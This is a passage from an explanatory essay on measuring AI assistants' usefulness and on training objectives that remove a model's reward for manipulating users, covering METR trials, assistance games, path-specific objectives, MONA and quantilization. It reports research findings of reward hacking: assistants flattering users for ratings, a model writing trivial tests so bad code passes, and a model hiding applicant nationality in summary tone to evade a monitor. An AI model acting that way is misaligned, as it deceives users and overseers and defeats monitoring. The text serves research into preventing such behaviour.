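*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial, which randomised tasks instead of people. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and recorded their screens as they worked.

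Fixing the tasks before the coin flip was important. Earlier studies had found gains of 14% to 51% in measures such as lines of code or changes submitted, but AI can raise those counts by making code longer or leading people to split one job into several.

| Estimate of AI's effect | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
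| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

On these figures, a task that took two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, while the developer would believe it had taken about 1 hour 36. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, which is what a rating is supposed to reflect.

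The slowdown may come partly from unreliable AI output, since developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. They also knew their projects unusually well, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to newer tools, or to people working on small or unfamiliar projects. Some developers found that AI made the work less tiring, a benefit that completion times don't measure.

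### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed more than 800 tasks. In an update on this trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%, but both confidence intervals include zero (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%).

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which the coin flip had ruled out AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made people choosier. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on each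 task.

Random assignment removes bias only among the tasks that people submit. Suppose AI cuts the time a developer needs by 10% on half of their tasks and by 50% on the other half. If all the tasks are equally long, the average saving is 30%. But if the developer submits all of the tasks where AI saves 10% and only a third of those where it saves 50%, the trial will measure a saving of 20%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

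METR listed several ways to redesign the study. More people might accept random assignment if the experiments were shorter and paid more. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from holding back tasks, but it would put off even more developers and make effects harder to detect. METR also listed giving everyone the same task.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a preliminary research note, reports a pilot of that last design. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

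Nobody in this pilot had to work without AI, so nobody had that reason to refuse. A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant can use the same design, because the unaided result cancels out:

$$(Y_A - Y_0) - (Y_B - Y_0) = Y_A - Y_B$$

But the comparison can't show whether either version is better than no assistant at all.

### Guessing the unaided result

It is much cheaper to ask people what they would have achieved without AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked in three ways how much more valuable AI had made their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median answer about speed was 3 times. METR separates value from speed because people take on extra tasks once AI makes them easy. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project.

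METR has doubts about the size of these estimates, because the developers in its first trial had been so wrong. Its own staff, who knew about that trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

An AI judge can make the guess instead. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) had one read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, a programming agent, and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time people actually spent gave time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR's researcher treats as a soft upper bound. Epoch AI, another research organisation, gives a reason for such caution in a similar analysis: without AI,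 engineers would build less, or build something different, rather than reproduce the same output by hand.

### A trial in learning

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some people an AI assistant, then measured what everyone could do without it. In the second of three experiments, they recruited 667 people in the United States to solve fraction problems online. Everyone first did three easy problems alone. One group then did 11 more with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other did the same 11 without it. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave both groups three more problems.

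The group with GPT-5 did better while it was available. Afterwards, that group solved 71% of the problems on average, compared with 77% in the control group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36). These figures cover only the 585 people who passed an attention check and solved at least one of the first three problems. People who had used GPT-5 also skipped more of the final problems, 10% against 7%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

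Participants knew that wrong answers wouldn't affect their pay, so the lower scores may partly reflect less effort. If they had been asked to rate GPT-5 while it was still giving them correct answers, they would probably have rated it highly.

### How many people a trial needs

Small differences are hard to separate from chance. With $n$ people in each group, the difference between two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations. A trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the 5% significance level when $d$ is about 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for $n$ gives

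$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2}{d^2}$$

For a difference of 0.2, this comes to 392 people per group. Liu and colleagues had about 290 per group, so their chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 was roughly two in three. Effects detected in studies with modest power tend to be overestimates, so the true difference may be smaller than the one they found.

Detecting half that difference would take 1,568 people per group. Harm to a small minority is even harder to detect. If an assistant lowers the results of 2% of its users by one standard deviation, perhaps by targeting them as the simulated therapy chatbot did, the average falls by only 0.02 standard deviations. A trial would need about 39,200 people per group to detect that change.

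Trials like this are therefore better for evaluating a finished assistant than for scoring single answers. Comparing two answers to one question could take 784 people who all needed help with that question, and a training run compares thousands of answers. A company with millions of users might instead learn from one result per conversation, since random errors average out in a large dataset. But it would need to know how each user's problem turned out, which it can't see for most advice.

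### Automatic checks of task success

A program can easily check some results, for example by running tests on code, comparing a maths answer with the known solution, or looking in a ticket system to see whether a booking exists. The developer can then reward only the answers that pass. The user's beliefs and mood don't affect this reward, so the booking assistant's false confirmations would get no reward. Wen and colleagues' models misled people much less when they were rewarded for correct answers.

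The check covers only what somebody thought to test. For Wen and colleagues' coding model, that was two easy tests. Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that AI agents could often produce working code for projects in their trial, but left out important documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules. Even in newer models, high scores don't guarantee work an employer would accept. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although two led its index of AI capabilities.

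A pass rate also has no baseline. An assistant might complete 90% of a team's tasks correctly when the team would have completed 95% without it. Finishing more pieces of work also doesn't guarantee a better final result. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton found that AI raised developers' code output by 30%, with no statistically significant gain in completed software. Colleagues still had to review the extra code, and the average review time grew from about 7 days to 10.5. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes another study in which developers wrote much more code with AI without a matching increase in new software.

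With personal advice, a program can check whether an email accepting a job was sent, but not whether the user should have taken the job.

### What people would pay to keep it

Economists often value free products by asking how much money people would want in return for giving them up. The answer can include benefits that no test measures, such as reassurance or company, and the question already compares having the assistant with not having it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a payment. The survey randomly offered each person one of seven amounts from $1 to $500.

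Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the share of people who accepted each amount to estimate that the average user would need $124.50 to give up generative AI for a month in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. For 115 million users, that is about $172 billion a year. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion by July 2026. The total rose after March because the number of users grew, while the value per user fell slightly.

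A minority of users account for much of this value. The median user in March would have accepted about $11, while 12% turned down even $500. The calculation caps each user's value at $500, so the average may be too low. But the question was hypothetical, and people may answer differently when real money is at stake. The calculation also leaves out wider effects such as addiction and the loss or gain of expertise.

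When people are asked how much money they would take to give up the assistant, they answer according to what they believe it does for them, so the same false belief that raises a user's rating also raises the amount they ask for. Suppose an assistant is worth $20 a month to a user by their own informed standards, but it has convinced them that it is worth $60. They turn down an offer of $40 to go without it for a month, and an economist concludes that they benefit from it by more than $40.

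Continued use of a product has the same weakness as a measure. Many developers in METR's first trial kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed them down. Some may have kept it because they found the work easier, which may be a good reason. Others may have believed they were working faster. We can't tell these motives apart from continued use alone.

Workers' answers are even harder to interpret. In METR's survey, the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because some people offered more than their entire estimated wage and partly because employers receive much of the benefit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep coding agents for three months. These are the company's resources,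 which people may give up more readily than their own money.

METR suggests actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month. That should discourage careless answers. It wouldn't correct false beliefs, but a researcher could check them by asking everyone for the lowest payment they would accept to give up AI, choosing at random who loses access, and comparing the two groups' work. If people who had asked for $200 did just as well without the assistant, they had probably overestimated how much it helped with their work.

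### When reliance lowers the baseline

Removing an assistant shows what it adds only if using it hasn't changed what the person can do alone. Suppose a student scores 60 alone and 75 with the assistant, a gain of 15. After a year of relying on it, the student would score only 50 alone. Removing the assistant would now show a gain of 25, even though the student still scores 75 with it.

| Effect on the student over the year | Score with help | Score alone | Gain when measured by switching off | Gain over the original 60 |
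|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill stays the same | 75 | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Student comes to rely on the assistant | 75 | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| Assistant also teaches the student | 75 | 70 | 5 | 15 |

A developer who rewarded the assistant for how far users' scores drop when it is switched off would therefore train it to weaken its users, and would penalise it for teaching them. Using payments as the reward has the same problem, because a student whose score would fall to 50 without the assistant has more reason to pay for continued access than one whose score would fall to 60.

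The original score isn't a perfect baseline either. Without the assistant, the student might have practised and reached 65 by the end of the year, in which case the assistant added only 10 points. Measuring its effect properly requires a randomly chosen group that never had the assistant, like the control group in the fractions experiment. That group practised on 11 problems, while many people in the other group had GPT-5 solve them. The later gap between the groups may well come from missed practice rather than lost skill, and Liu and colleagues say that AI at least displaces practice.

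How people used GPT-5 also seems to matter. The 61% who said they mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification and 89% for those who reported not using it. People chose how to use it, so the type of use may not have caused these differences. But Liu and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which practising maths with GPT-4 lowered high-school students' later unaided scores, and a version built to act as a tutor did less harm. Their own experiment lasted about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether the effect lasts or grows.

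Reliance could also distort trials that randomise tasks, like METR's. One of its developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers have become slower without AI, it will look more useful than it would have compared with their former speed. Correcting for this would require similar developers who had never relied on AI, and they are increasingly hard to find.

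Relying on an assistant can still be a sensible choice. Many people happily leave long division to a calculator, and a user may prefer to spend the time learning something else. But users can choose well only if they know what they are losing. To find out, a company could randomly assign users to two versions of an assistant and ask everyone to complete a task alone at the end. This would show which version left people more capable. Few companies could keep a large group of people away from AI for a year, but in this experiment participants would go without help only during the test.

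## Designs that give the assistant no reason to influence the rating

The replacements described so far change what the developer measures, whether that is a later rating, a better-informed verdict or an exam result. The assistant still gets more reward whenever that measure rises, whatever the cause. Other proposals change the assistant's objective so that it gains less, or nothing, by influencing the user's judgment.

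### Treating a rating as evidence

An assistance game is a formal model in which an assistant serves a person's goals while uncertain what they are. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the basic version as a game between a human and a robot. It has a set of states the world can be in, actions for each player, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function whose parameters $\theta$ represent what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values and learns more by watching what the human does. Both players try to maximise the same total:

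$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, R(s_t,\, a^H_t,\, a^R_t;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the two players' actions, and $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. A thumbs-up is one of the human's actions. It adds nothing to the total by itself, but the assistant can learn something about $\theta$ from it.

Suppose an assistant has written an answer that is good with probability 0.6. If it asks for a rating neutrally, users give a thumbs-up to 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If it flatters them first, they give a thumbs-up to 90% of good answers and 85% of bad ones.

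| | Neutral request | After flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 60% | 88% |
| Chance the answer is good after a thumbs-up | 80% | 61% |
| Chance the answer is good after a thumbs-down | 30% | 50% |

The chance of a thumbs-up is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 after the neutral request and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.88 after flattery. The share of thumbs-up answers that are good is therefore 0.48/0.60 = 80% after the neutral request and 0.54/0.88 = 61% after flattery.

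An assistant that maximises ratings will flatter, but one rewarded according to whether the user ends up with a good answer does better by asking for ratings neutrally. Suppose it can replace a poorly rated answer with a new one that is good half the time. After a neutral request, it keeps the answers with a thumbs-up and replaces the rest, so the user gets a good answer in 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68% of cases. After flattery, even an answer with a thumbs-down is as likely to be good as a new one, so the rating can't improve the decision to keep or replace it, and the figure stays at 60%.

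The model also allows for users who act differently because an assistant is learning from them. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two office supplies, then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the human and a paperclip 0.49. Making two staples would give the human the most value from their own items, but the robot would conclude that staples matter more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot learns to make 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own two items but gains about 4 from the robot's.

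People do seem to teach this way. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports an experiment with recipes in which participants succeeded more often with a robot that expected them to teach than with one that didn't. One participant said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes quickly. Chatbot users may do something similar when they give a decent answer a thumbs-down to discourage an annoying habit.

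### When the assistant misreads the user

In the flattery example, the assistant avoids flattery only because it knows how flattery affects ratings. If it treats a thumbs-up from a flattered user the same as one from a user asked neutrally, it will believe the answer is 80% likely to be good when the true figure is 61%, and it will have no reason to avoid flattery. If it wrongly believes that flattered users rate more candidly, it will flatter them to learn more. To estimate the figures in the table, a developer would have to try both ways of asking on answers of known quality, which are hard to find for personal advice.

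Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), shows that a robot's performance can depend heavily on its model of the user. In one setting, a human who is still learning which option is best chooses options only to send messages to a robot. The pair can learn as efficiently as possible if the robot decodes the messages as the human intended, but can do arbitrarily badly if it doesn't. The thesis also shows that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can go on making mistakes indefinitely.

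The 2016 definition also treats $\theta$ as fixed, but users' goals change, sometimes because of the assistant. An assistance game doesn't specify whether a user's earlier or later goals should define the payoff, which is the same problem that arose with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games primarily an analytical tool. He thought they could improve near-term systems, but that existing inference methods couldn't track the uncertainty that truly advanced systems would require.

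### Assistance games at a larger scale

Earlier experiments used games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, set in a world of blocks like that of the video game Minecraft. The human has a blueprint for a house that the assistant can't see. Both players gain a point whenever either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose a point for each mistake.

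A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, probably because early guesses about an unseen house were usually wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could get more reward by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself. Their algorithm separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the human's next moves, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible futures and choose a move.

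Training also required a simulated human. Simulated players that pursued the goal as well as they could were unrealistically fast. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Simulated players that only imitated recorded games finished about 9%, and those that combined imitation with planning finished 26%. With this last kind of player, the assistant built about a quarter of each house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179.

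The assistant also helped real people, who placed and removed significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It learned from corrections too. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

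These results show that an assistant can handle a huge number of possible goals, but they provide little evidence about manipulation, because the blueprint never changes, the player can always see it, and a program counts the correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their assistant with one trained on ratings, because they thought single moves, such as a step to the left, would be hard to judge.

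They outline, but don't test, a version for chatbots. A developer would write descriptions of many tasks and have one language model play a user who knows the task while the assistant tries to help. Another model would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score. This would remove the user's rating from the reward, but the assistant could gain by fooling the judge, as Kenton and colleagues' maths solver did.

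### Ignoring reward gained by changing the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the reward for influence directly. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify how it should be and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A user's political beliefs are an example. The developer scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would after some default action. If $Z_a$ is the user's state of mind after action $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is their state after the default action $\bar a$, the objective changes as follows:

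$$\text{ordinary: } R(a,\, Z_a) \qquad\qquad \text{path-specific: } R(a,\, Z_{\bar a})$$

In one illustration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its points as if pushing left the person in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, this agent still takes the short path.

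In the flattery example, the developer could treat the user's mood as delicate and the neutral request as the default. The assistant would then receive the reward predicted for a user whose mood is what it would have been after a neutral request. The predicted chance of a thumbs-up would be 60% with or without flattery, so flattery would no longer add 28 percentage points.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated recommender system whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. Ordinary training gradually favoured systems that made users' tastes more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. They didn't stop it, and even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat. The method removes the reward for changing users but doesn't prevent the change, so it is safe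 only if accidental influence is mostly harmless. An assistant that already agreed with people too often could keep doing so.

The developer also needs a causal model of how replies affect users and a way to observe users' state of mind. Experiments alone aren't enough to estimate effects over more than one step, so the developer must use simulations or make further assumptions.

Deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical choice, and it is awkward to make for an assistant because much of an assistant's help comes from changing what people believe. If all beliefs are delicate, the assistant gets no reward for convincing someone that two medicines are dangerous together, but if only mood is delicate, it can still gain reward by falsely telling someone that a booking is confirmed.

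### Rewarding one step at a time

Some forms of influence take several turns. Suppose an assistant asks about a user's insecurities, which lowers its reward for that turn by 0.1 but allows a later reply to earn an extra 0.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two and encourages the question. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead trains each step only on its own reward, so the loss of 0.1 discourages the question.

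An assistant that ignored the future completely would be bad at long tasks. In MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, an overseer therefore judges how useful each step looks for the rest of the task. The step's reward is

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Any planning then has to make sense to the overseer, because later rewards never count towards earlier steps.

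In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

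In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers made the applicant's nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. In one case it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality didn't affect its decisions.

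The overseer has to base approval on whether a step looks sensible, without seeing how it turned out. When the researchers instead based approval on the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the model again included the hidden nationality. Farquhar and colleagues object to Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings because training on outcomes can teach strategies that nobody understands.

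Hindsight can expose a false claim about a television that an immediate judgment would miss, while MONA removes the reward for using early replies to set up later manipulation. MONA can't stop an assistant from flattering the user within a single reply, as its developers acknowledge, and the assistant can still gain by misleading the overseer. Most of the evidence of harm from user ratings concerns faults within a single reply, so MONA would need to be combined with another method.

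MONA also sacrifices good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited. They presented it as preparation for much more capable systems.

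### Penalising drift

A developer can also keep the reward the same but limit how strongly training optimizes for it. The usual method is the drift penalty in standard RLHF, which discourages answers that the starting model would almost never have written. Some of those answers earn high rewards only because of errors in the reward model.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the penalty works depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are. If very large errors are extremely rare (light-tailed), loosening the penalty can make answers better and better. If they are less rare (heavy-tailed), a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

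For example, suppose training raises the share of a one-in-a-million kind of answer to 1%. KL divergence, the standard measure of drift, is about 0.08. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an answer that rare might be overrated by about 5 points, which adds 0.05 to the average reward. With a penalty weight of 1, this gain is smaller than the penalty of 0.08. If the error is instead 1,000 points, the average reward rises by 10, although 99% of the answers are no better than before.

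Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed errors, but they warn that future rewards may have heavy-tailed ones. A reward equal to the predicted chance of a thumbs-up can't have this problem, because it never exceeds 1.

Light tails don't make every error harmless, however. In the earlier example of choosing among a hundred answers, quality and persuasiveness were both normally distributed. With a drift penalty of weight $\lambda$, training on the same ratings changes average quality by

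$$\frac{\sigma_q^2 + \rho\,\sigma_q\sigma_p}{\lambda}$$

With the same spreads and a correlation of −0.6, this is −0.2/λ. A stronger penalty makes the loss smaller but can't turn it into a gain. The penalty also preserves any flattery already in the starting model.

### Choosing among the better answers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed another limit, called quantilization. The developer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people would ordinarily do, and ranks the actions by expected reward. The system then picks at random from, say, the top tenth instead of taking the best. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is probably safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten.

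If a system chooses at random from the top-rated tenth of a trusted distribution of actions, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was in that distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected harm is therefore also at most ten times that of sampling from the whole distribution. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a dangerous manipulation that always gets the highest rating. A system that picks the highest-rated of all possible answers will always choose it. Choosing the best of 100 random answers produces it about 1% of the time, and choosing at random from the top tenth produces it 0.1% of the time.

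Quantilization does much less to prevent ordinary flattery. In the earlier example, where quality and persuasiveness are independent, an answer from the top tenth is above average by about 0.8 in quality and 3.1 in persuasiveness, compared with 1.1 and 4.5 for the highest-rated of a hundred answers. Both gains are about 30% smaller, so persuasion still accounts for four-fifths of the gain in the rating.

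Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out when the guarantee holds. Suppose the starting model's answers are overrated by $k$ points on average and none is underrated. An answer picked from the top share $q$ is then overrated by at most $k/q$ on average. With $k = 0.05$ and $q = 0.1$, that limit is half a point. But users sometimes underrate good advice, which weakens the guarantee if the underrating is limited and removes it if there is no limit.

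Carey also tested quantilization in three games where the score given to the program differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for instance, a program could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilization gave better results than full optimisation in all three games. However, it clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one game and did somewhat worse in the other two. If a developer can get similar results by imitating good answers, there is little reason to use the ratings.

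Long conversations weaken the protection further. If an assistant picks from the top tenth of replies at each of three turns, a particular sequence of replies can become 1,000 times as likely as it would be without that selection. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. An assistant's starting model isn't an obvious candidate, since it may already flatter people. Recording good human advisers on every subject users ask about would be expensive.

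*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that limits on the amount of optimisation are unlikely to be cost-effective, because they restrict useful planning as much as harmful planning. It assesses short-horizon training such as MONA more favourably, since this can leave performance over short periods intact.
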